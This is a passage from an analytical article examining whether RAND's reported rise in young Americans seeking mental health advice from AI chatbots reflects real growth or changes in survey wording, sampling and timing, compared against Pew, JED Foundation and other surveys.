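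The earlier survey included more than 900 minors, so chance is unlikely to explain the doubling among them. High school students may have caught up with older users, but a change in how the researchers reached minors or what they asked them could produce the same pattern.

### How the question changed

McBain and colleagues asked about "generative AI" in the earlier survey and about "AI chatbots" in November. They also made several other changes, most of which probably raised the November figure.

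| Earlier survey | November 2025 survey | Probable effect on the November figure |
|---|---|---|
| "Generative AI" | "AI chatbots" | Up |
| Sad, angry or nervous | Sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Up |
| Three examples | Five examples | Up |
| A first question about any use of generative AI | No such question in published accounts | Up, if nonusers skipped the rest |
| "Advice or help" | Possibly "mental health advice" | Down, if respondents saw that phrase |

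"Generative AI" is a technical term. The researchers defined it for respondents, but a 13-year-old who chats with My AI on Snapchat might still not have realized that it counted. "AI chatbot" is closer to what young people would call it.

The older term is also broader, which has the opposite effect. Someone who searched Google for how to stop a panic attack and read the AI-written answer at the top had used generative AI, but might not say they had used a chatbot. This effect is probably smaller than that of the clearer wording, though no published result shows which is larger.

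Adding "stressed" can only widen the question. Its effect depends on how many young people had asked a chatbot for help when stressed but never when sad, angry or nervous. A student who panics before an exam could have said yes to either version, because nervousness and stress overlap so much. The new word mainly adds people who have too much to do and want practical help, such as a study plan.

The two new examples in November were Meta AI and Character.AI. Examples remind people of things they have done, so a teenager who had confided in a Character.AI persona might not have thought of it when reading the earlier, shorter list.

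The earlier survey's opening question, about any use of generative AI, may also affect the comparison. If answering no ended the survey, anyone who answered no because they misunderstood the term was not asked whether they had sought advice. McBain and colleagues do not say in the paper itself whether the survey worked this way.

No published figure separates the effect of the wording from real growth. The table shows how much difference the wording could make if some November respondents who said yes would have said no to the earlier question.

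| Yes answers due to the new wording | Comparable November share | Increase from 13.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 17.3% | 32% |
| 1 in 5 | 15.4% | 17% |
| 3 in 10 | 13.4% | 3% |

The new wording could account for the whole rise only if almost a third of the people who said yes would have said no to the old wording. That seems like a lot for one extra feeling, two extra examples and a more familiar term. One in 10 would not be surprising, and that alone would bring the increase below 40%.

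The researchers could have measured the effect of the change in wording by asking a random half of the November respondents the old question. Apart from sampling error, any difference between the two halves would have come from the wording. No such test appears in any published account.

### How the sample changed

The November respondents all came from RAND's panel, while a large part of the earlier sample probably came from Ipsos' KnowledgePanel. The RAND members also partly differed between the two surveys, because the youth panel had grown so much that nearly half of those available in November had joined after the earlier survey.

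Weighting makes both samples resemble the population in age, sex and race, but members of the two panels can still differ in how readily they use chatbots or admit to it. If half of the earlier sample came from each panel, and the true share among RAND's members was 19.2% both times, the share among KnowledgePanel's members would have to be only 7% to produce an overall figure of 13.1%. It is hard to believe that the two panels differ that much.

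A smaller gap between the panels is plausible. If the earlier shares were 15.1% on RAND's panel and 11.1% on KnowledgePanel, the share among RAND's members would have risen by 4.1 points, or 27%, instead of 6.1 points. Probability panels commonly miss official figures by two or three points, so a four-point gap between two of them would not be unusual.

Differences in how parents gave permission may be one source of such a gap. In the survey behind Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), parents on KnowledgePanel first answered questions about their teenager and then decided whether the teenager could take part. If the earlier survey worked the same way, parents knew roughly what their children would be asked. In November, RAND could send the survey directly to any child whose parents had given blanket permission. Some teenagers may have been more willing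 to say yes when no parent had seen the topic first.

This would raise the figure for minors without affecting young adults, who need no permission on either panel. The results fit that pattern, but a real increase among high school students would produce it too. McBain and colleagues could check by recalculating the earlier figure from RAND's members alone, although the sample would be smaller.

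Some young people may have answered both surveys. If RAND invited all 1,138 members to the earlier survey, half of them responded, and those respondents took the November survey at the same rate as everyone else, roughly 280 people answered both. The real number could be quite different, since people who answer one survey are often the ones who answer the next.

An overlap of that size would make the rise slightly more certain. People tend to give the same answer twice, so less of the difference between the surveys would come from who happened to respond. With 280 repeat respondents and a moderate correlation between their answers, the margin of error for the difference would shrink from about 4.5 points to 4.2.

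Taking the first survey could also change a person's second answer. A respondent who learned from the March questions that people ask chatbots about their feelings might then have tried it. Another might have noticed that answering yes led to more questions, and said no in November to finish sooner. The first effect would raise the November figure and the second would lower it, but neither is likely to be large.

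People who answered both surveys would be more useful to study. Those who changed their answer from no to yes may have started seeking advice from chatbots between the surveys. A change from yes to no would be a contradiction, because the question asks whether a person has ever sought advice, so the number of these changes would indicate how reliable the question is. The researchers have not published this comparison.

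### Eight or nine months, not a year

Published accounts disagree about when the earlier survey took place. McBain and colleagues write in the earlier paper that they questioned respondents between February and March 2025. KPRC, AJMC and Psychiatric News Alert date that survey to 2024 in their reports on the later paper. RAND says it took place "a year earlier."

The earlier paper is the better source for the survey's date because the researchers describe their own fieldwork in it, and *JAMA Network Open* accepted it in August 2025, within months of the survey. NBC News also dated the survey to early 2025, according to a summary titled *Nearly One In Five Young People Use AI Chatbots*. Three outlets mistakenly gave the date as 2024, so the error may come from the later paper or from material the journal sent to reporters.

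The correct dates make the growth look faster. An increase of 47% in eight and a half months would be about 72% over a year at the same pace. If the earlier survey had taken place in mid-2024, about 17 months before the later one, the same increase would be 31% a year.

Neither annual rate is worth quoting, because two surveys cannot show whether use grew at a steady pace. It might have jumped when the school year began in September, or grown mostly in the spring. The evidence can only place the rise between early 2025 and November 2025.

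### Why "ever use" tends to rise

Because the question has no time limit, the share of a fixed group who have ever sought advice cannot fall, even if every earlier user has stopped.

In the eight and a half months between the two surveys, about 7% of Americans aged 12 to 21 turned 22 and left the group, and about as many children turned 12 and joined it. The earlier survey found that about 22% of the oldest age group and 6% of the youngest had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, so this turnover alone would have lowered the national figure by roughly one point, to 12%. If both surveys are accurate and comparable, about seven in every 100 young people sought such advice for the first time between the two surveys.

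An increase that large could have happened without the habit spreading faster than before. ChatGPT had been available for about 27 months at the earlier survey and nearly 36 at the later one. If the same number of people had started using it for mental health advice each month since its release, the share would have grown from 13.1% to about 17% by November, leaving aside turnover. Few people can have used it this way in the first months, so the monthly number of new users was probably already above the average by early 2025.

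McBain says in RAND's release that "the speed of growth is attention-grabbing." But most of the rise to 19.2% could have come from new users arriving at an ordinary pace while earlier users were still counted. A measure of how often young people seek advice would better show whether they are seeking more of it.

### Monthly use did not grow

Both surveys asked users how often they sought advice. In the earlier one, McBain and colleagues found that 65.5% did so at least monthly. In November it was 42.8%. Multiplying each by the share who had ever sought advice gives the monthly users as a share of all young people:

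0.655 × 13.1% = 8.6%

0.428 × 19.2% = 8.2%

| How often | Earlier survey | November 2025 survey | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least monthly | 8.6% | 8.2% | −0.4 |
| Less often | 4.5% | 11.0% | +6.5 |
| All who had ever sought advice | 13.1% | 19.2% | +6.1 |

The estimated number of people who sought advice at least monthly was about 3.5 million in both surveys. All of the measured growth was among people who sought advice less than once a month, whose share of respondents more than doubled. In a passage KPRC quotes, the researchers write that 1 in 12 respondents sought advice monthly or more often, which is about the same as the earlier survey's 8.6%. RAND does not mention this similarity in its release. It reports the share of users who sought advice at least monthly in November, but not the earlier share of 65.5%.

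Weekly use shows no obvious growth either. McBain and colleagues report that 38 of the 1,055 people who answered the earlier survey's question sought advice at least weekly, which is 3.6% before weighting. In November the weighted share was about 3.2%. The two figures are not strictly comparable because only the later one is weighted, but they don't suggest a 47% increase.

These estimates come from small groups, so monthly use could have risen or fallen substantially. With a design effect of 2, the change could be anywhere from a fall of 3.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.0, or in relative terms, from a fall of 36% to a rise of 43%.

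The comparison also depends on the answer options. In the earlier survey, the next option below "once per month or more" was "hardly ever," so a student who asked ChatGPT for advice every six weeks had no accurate choice. "Hardly ever" may have sounded too rare, so some such students probably chose "once per month or more." If the November survey offered something like "a few times a year," these students would have picked that instead and left the monthly group without changing how often they used ChatGPT.

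The published accounts give the November shares for daily, weekly and monthly use but not the wording of the other answer options. The similar figures of 8.6% and 8.2% are good evidence against a large jump in regular use only if both surveys offered the same or nearly the same options.

If they were, there are two good explanations for why all the growth was among occasional users. Many young people may have tried a chatbot for advice during 2025 and not made a habit of it, as often happens with a new product. Or the new wording may have prompted more occasional users to say yes, such as those who had once asked for a study plan when stressed. Someone who confides in a chatbot every week would probably have said yes to either version of the question, but someone who did it once may need the right word or example to remember it.

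### The case for a real rise and the case for caution

The strongest evidence for a real rise is that no other single explanation is large enough to account for the gap. Chance would rarely produce a difference of 6.1 points. To explain it on its own, the wording would have to account for nearly a third of the yes answers, or the panels would have to differ enormously. A real rise also wouldn't require new users to consult chatbots often, since one conversation in eight months is enough to be counted.

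Young people were using AI more for other purposes in the same period. In RAND's youth panel, the share of students using it for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026). A student who already uses ChatGPT for essays is more likely to ask it about a bad day than one who has never used it. It would be surprising if the share who had ever asked for emotional advice stayed at 13% while homework use grew this much.

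The rise calls for caution because the effects of several survey changes can add up. Three or four of the changes to the question probably raised the November figure, and the change of panels may have done so too. If together they added more than 1.6 points, the lower end of the confidence interval for the rise, the remaining rise would no longer be statistically significant. For that to happen, only about one in 12 of November's yes answers would have to result from these changes. If they added three points, the comparable increase would be 3.1 points, or 24%.

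Use may still have risen, even though the size of the increase is uncertain. A rise of three points would mean more than a million additional young people, and statistical significance is a poor guide when there were good reasons to expect growth. But neither the age pattern nor the flat monthly use helps to show whether the rise reflects new behavior or a broader survey question, because both explanations predict roughly what the surveys found.

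The share of young people who had ever sought this kind of advice very probably grew during 2025, but probably by less than the 6.1-point difference between the surveys. RAND's 40% accurately compares the two published figures. As an estimate of one year's change in behavior, it covers the wrong length of time, and it is too high if the new question and panel had even a modest effect. It also doesn't measure regular use, which is what many readers will take "use" to mean.

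## What other surveys found with different questions

Other surveys put the share of young Americans who turn to chatbots for emotional or mental health support between 12% and nearly two-thirds. The researchers surveyed different age groups, asked different questions and recruited respondents in different ways.

### Pew's survey of teenagers

Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 between September 25 and October 9, 2025, a few weeks before RAND's November survey. Ipsos recruited them through parents on KnowledgePanel, the probability panel that also supplied part of RAND's earlier sample.

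Pew asked teenagers whether they ever use a chatbot like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai, and 64% said they did. It then asked those users, "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" and listed eight uses in random order. Eighteen percent of the chatbot users, or 12% of all the teenagers surveyed, said yes to "Get emotional support or advice."

Pew's 12% is the figure to compare with RAND's 19.2%, because both are shares of everyone surveyed. The 18% is closer to RAND's figure only because it leaves out teenagers who don't use chatbots. Pew's published margin of error of 3.3 points applies to results near 50%. For a result of 12%, the margin is about 2.1 points, which gives a range of roughly 10% to 14%.

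Pew's response rate across all stages of recruitment was 1.2%, slightly below the roughly 1.6% for minors on RAND's panel. Of the 2,067 eligible parents who answered, 449 did not let Pew contact their teenager.

### Two surveys of young adults

Pew also surveyed adults of all ages from February 17 to 23, 2026. Among those aged 18 to 29, 1 in 5 said they ever use chatbots for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Pew normally surveys adults through its own probability panel.

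Researchers at Rutgers and Harvard got a much higher figure from a survey of 1,500 people aged 18 to 24, published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026. According to Wong (2026), in *More than 1 in 3 US young adults report using generative AI*, 34.1% had ever used generative AI chatbots for mental health support, and 27% had done so in the past month. It is unclear when the researchers did the survey, exactly how they worded the question, and whether they selected people at random or used an opt-in panel. The selection method matters most, since opt-in samples of adults had more than twice the average error of probability panels in Pew's comparison.

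### Two surveys that include younger children

The highest figure comes from the JED Foundation, a mental health advocacy group that surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 in schools across the country. According to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), 90% had used a chatbot. Nearly two-thirds used one for schoolwork and also either as a companion or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

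OPB also reports on a survey by the online safety group Common Sense Media, which found that nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion for any purpose. By age 13, the share was nearly three-quarters. The article doesn't give this survey's figures for emotional support alone or explain how either organization chose its respondents.

The two surveys are hard to reconcile. If half of 9- to 12-year-olds and all 13- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot, the share for the whole age range would be about 78%, which is still lower than JED's 90%. JED's sample may contain few younger children, its schools may not be typical, or its question may have covered more products. Whatever the reason, JED's results probably don't describe all Americans aged 9 to 17.

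| Survey | Dates | Sample | Recruitment | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier survey | February to March 2025 | 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 | Random, from two panels | Ever sought advice or help from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| Pew, teenagers | September 25 to October 9, 2025 | 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 | Random, through parents | Ever used chatbots to "get emotional support or advice" | 12% |
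| November 2025 survey | November 2025 | 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 | Random, from RAND's panel | Ever sought advice or help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Pew, adults | February 17 to 23, 2026 | Adults of all ages (result is for 18 to 29) | Probably random | Ever use chatbots for emotional support | 1 in 5 |
| Rutgers and Harvard | Published November 2026 | 1,500 people aged 18 to 24 | Unclear | Used chatbots for mental health support (exact question unclear) | 34.1% ever, 27% in the past month |
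| JED Foundation | Reported October 2026 | 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 | Through schools, selection unclear | Use for schoolwork and also as a companion or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed (exact question unclear) | Nearly two-thirds |
| Common Sense Media | Reported October 2026 | Tweens and teens, number unclear | Unclear | Ever used a chatbot or AI companion for anything | Nearly half at ages 9 to 12 |

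### How much age explains

Pew's teenagers were younger than RAND's respondents, which explains part of the gap between Pew's 12% and RAND's 19.2%, but most of the gap remains after matching the ages.

RAND's results imply that about 8% of people aged 12 to 14 and about 24% of those aged 15 to 17 had asked a chatbot for advice. That would put the share for ages 13 to 17 at about 17% or 18%, still five or six points above Pew's. Chance could produce a difference of about four and a half points between two samples of this size, so chance probably isn't the whole explanation either.

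The two Pew surveys can be combined to estimate a figure for RAND's full age range. If 12% of minors and 20% of people aged 18 to 21 get emotional support from chatbots, the overall share is about 15%, or 6.4 million people, compared with RAND's 8.2 million. This estimate is rough because it treats 12-year-olds like older teenagers and 20-year-olds like people in their late twenties, and because it combines two questions that Pew asked four months apart. But it suggests that Pew would have gotten a lower figure than RAND from the same people.

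The Rutgers and Harvard figure of 34.1% is well above RAND's 24.1% for people aged 18 to 21, and the older respondents don't explain the gap. If the share among those aged 18 to 21 were 24.1% in both surveys, about 47% of those aged 22 to 24 would need to have used a chatbot for mental health support to reach that total. A rate that high is very unlikely given Pew's figure of 1 in 5 for all adults under 30.

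### How much wording explains

A 17-year-old Massachusetts student in OPB's article asks a chatbot to help her put her tasks in order when she has too many. She would fit JED's description because she is overwhelmed, and she could reasonably say yes to RAND's question about advice or help when stressed. In Pew's survey, she would probably choose "get help with schoolwork" and might well say no to emotional support.

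Another student, aged 15, was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He fits all three descriptions, although he might not consider reassurance about his grades "emotional support."

Pew listed schoolwork, casual conversation and emotional support as separate items, so teenagers could sort each use into the one that fit best. RAND gave respondents only one question in which to report anything they had done with a chatbot while upset. If wording alone explained the gap between the two surveys at ages 13 to 17, about three in ten of those who said yes to RAND would have said no to Pew. That is a large share, but "emotional support" is a much narrower phrase than "advice or help when feeling stressed."

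Pew's wording is broader than RAND's in that it doesn't mention a mood, so a calm teenager who asks for advice about a friend could say yes. Pew also asked about casual conversation separately from support, and 16% of teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation. The share who had used one for either purpose could be from 16% to 28%, depending on how many did both.

Pew's opening question may have slightly lowered its 12% figure. A teenager who tried ChatGPT once after a breakup and then stopped might say they do not "ever use" chatbots, and Pew would not have asked them about emotional support. If a fifth of the nonusers had once tried a chatbot, and 18% of them had asked it for support, the figure would rise by about one point.

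A larger share of JED's sample used chatbots, but that explains only the smaller part of why its figure is so much higher. If 90% of Pew's teenagers had used chatbots, and 18% of those users had sought emotional support, Pew's result would have been 16%. The difference between 16% and JED's nearly two-thirds must come from the question or from the kind of students JED surveyed. A student can meet JED's description by using a chatbot only for companionship, or by using one while lonely without asking it for advice.

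Researchers did not ask random halves of the same sample these different questions in any of these surveys, so the effect of the wording is an inference. Still, it is fairly clear that figures are higher when a question covers more situations.

### How much the time window explains

The Rutgers and Harvard survey shows the effect of a time limit more directly, because the same people gave both answers. Limiting the count to the past month lowered the figure by about a fifth, from 34.1% to 27%.

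A surprisingly large share of those who had ever used a chatbot for mental health support, nearly 80%, had done so within the past month. In RAND's November survey, only 42.8% of users sought advice at least monthly.

The two measures differ slightly. A student who asks a chatbot for advice twice a year is not a monthly user, but would count as a past-month user if one of those times was last week. If people in RAND's "less than monthly" group sought advice every three months on average, about a third of them would have done so in any given month. The past-month share of users would then be about 62%, still well below 80%.

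The Rutgers and Harvard respondents were more likely than RAND's to have used chatbots this way, and those who had seem to have done it more often. Their past-month figure of 27% is higher than the 24.1% of RAND's respondents aged 18 to 21 who had *ever* sought advice. The different time windows can't explain this, because anyone who used a chatbot in the past month also counts as having ever used one.

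An opt-in sample could explain why the 34.1% figure is higher than RAND's, because people who sign up for online surveys may use chatbots more. A later survey date or a broader question could also explain the gap. Without the recruitment method and the exact wording, we can't tell which explanation is right, so the 34.1% is weak evidence that RAND's figure is too low.

### How parents may have affected the answers

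Pew's results add somewhat to the concern that minors hide this kind of use. Pew asked parents whether they were okay with their teenager using chatbots for each of the eight purposes. For emotional support or advice, 18% were okay with it and 58% were not, making it the only use that most parents opposed.

Parents answered Pew's survey before their teenagers did, so some teenagers may not have admitted to using chatbots this way. That would make the 12% too low and could explain part of the gap with RAND, but neither organization has published a test of this explanation.

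Parents also underestimate how much their children use chatbots. In Pew's survey, 51% of parents said their teenager used them, while 64% of teenagers said they did. Asking only parents would therefore be a poor way to measure use for emotional support, which most parents oppose.

### Whether the same groups stand out

RAND found that females were nearly twice as likely as males to have sought advice. Pew Research Center reports that teenage boys and girls are about equally likely to use chatbots, mostly for the same purposes, and does not mention a difference in using them for emotional support. Pew surveyed about 700 teenagers of each sex, so it would probably have detected a gap as large as RAND's, such as 16% of girls and 8% of boys, but it could have missed a smaller one, such as 14% and 10%.

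Pew found that 21% of Black teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers. The 13-point gap between Black and White teenagers has a margin of error of about seven points. Pew recruited extra Black and Hispanic families, so this comparison includes 279 Black teenagers. RAND's comparison of monthly use is probably based on about 25 Black users.

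Black teenagers in Pew's survey were more likely than White teenagers to use chatbots for nearly everything, but the relative gap was widest for emotional support.

| Use | Black teenagers | White teenagers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with schoolwork | 60% | 49% | 1.2 |
| News | 29% | 15% | 1.9 |
| Casual conversation | 22% | 14% | 1.6 |
| Emotional support or advice | 21% | 8% | 2.6 |

Pew's result gives some support to RAND's finding that Black users sought advice more often, though Pew measured whether teenagers had ever sought it and RAND measured how often users did. Published accounts of RAND's November survey report no difference between Black and White respondents in ever having sought advice. If a gap as large as Pew's existed across RAND's whole age range, it should have been visible in that survey.

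Part of the difference Pew found between Black and White teenagers may come from how openly they answered. Among Black parents, 27% were okay with their child getting emotional support from a chatbot, compared with 17% of White parents, so Black teenagers may have had less reason to hide that they did.

JED's survey measured mental health alongside chatbot use, which the RAND-led surveys did not. Students who used AI when emotionally distressed reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, according to OPB. Some link is inevitable, because only students who experience distress can use AI while distressed. JED's research director, Kayla Anderson, said the data do not show whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or whether struggling students are more likely to turn to AI.

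### Whether other surveys show growth

Pew's and RAND's surveys took place only weeks apart, but their figures for ages 13 to 17 differ by five or six points. Use is very unlikely to have grown that much in between, so differences in method can move the estimate by nearly as much as the 6.1-point rise between RAND's two surveys. RAND's change of wording between its surveys was smaller than the difference between its question and Pew's, so it probably had a smaller effect.

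A better test of growth would repeat one question on one panel, as RAND has done for homework. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports that 48% of students from middle school through college used AI for homework in May 2025, and 62% did in December.

The 1,214 students in the December sample were aged 12 to 29, according to MeriTalk SLG. RAND set up the youth panel for people aged 12 to 21, so the May sample was probably younger. Older students use AI more, so adding them could raise the overall figure even if nobody changed their habits.

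The results by school level mostly avoid this problem, because adding people in their twenties could hardly affect the figures for middle or high school students. Prothero (2026), in *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*, reports that the use of AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% among middle school students and from 49% to 60% among high school students.

However, it may have affected the total. eSchool News reported that use among college students stayed roughly steady. If a third of the students were in middle school, 45% in high school and the rest in college, the increases in the two younger groups would raise the overall figure by about 10 points, not 14. A larger share of older students in December probably explains most of the other four points, since college use would otherwise have had to rise by about 17 points. The school-level figures are therefore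 better evidence of growth than the total.

The homework figures follow the same age pattern as RAND's surveys on mental health advice, in which the share roughly doubled among minors and barely changed among young adults. Both homework figures come from RAND's youth panel, so a change of panel company cannot explain the pattern. This makes it more plausible that high school students were catching up with older users in 2025, and that the rise in advice-seeking among minors was not just a product of the new question and sample.

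The increase in homework use shows that more teenagers had become used to asking a chatbot for help. It doesn't show that more of them were distressed, or that distressed teenagers had become more inclined to confide in one. A 14-year-old who started using Gemini for algebra in the fall counts toward the increase whether or not she has ever mentioned her feelings to it.

Wider use of AI could still have produced part of the rise in advice-seeking. If the share of minors asking chatbots for mental health advice had grown at the same rate as homework use, it would have risen from about 8% in early 2025 to between 9.5% and 12%. RAND's November results imply about 16%. By this rough estimate, wider use explains between a fifth and a half of the measured rise among minors, and the rest would have to come from the new question, the new sample, chance or a greater willingness to ask chatbots about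 feelings.

Pew's February 2026 survey provides a later figure but does not continue any of these series. It covered only adults, so it cannot show whether use among minors kept growing after November 2025.
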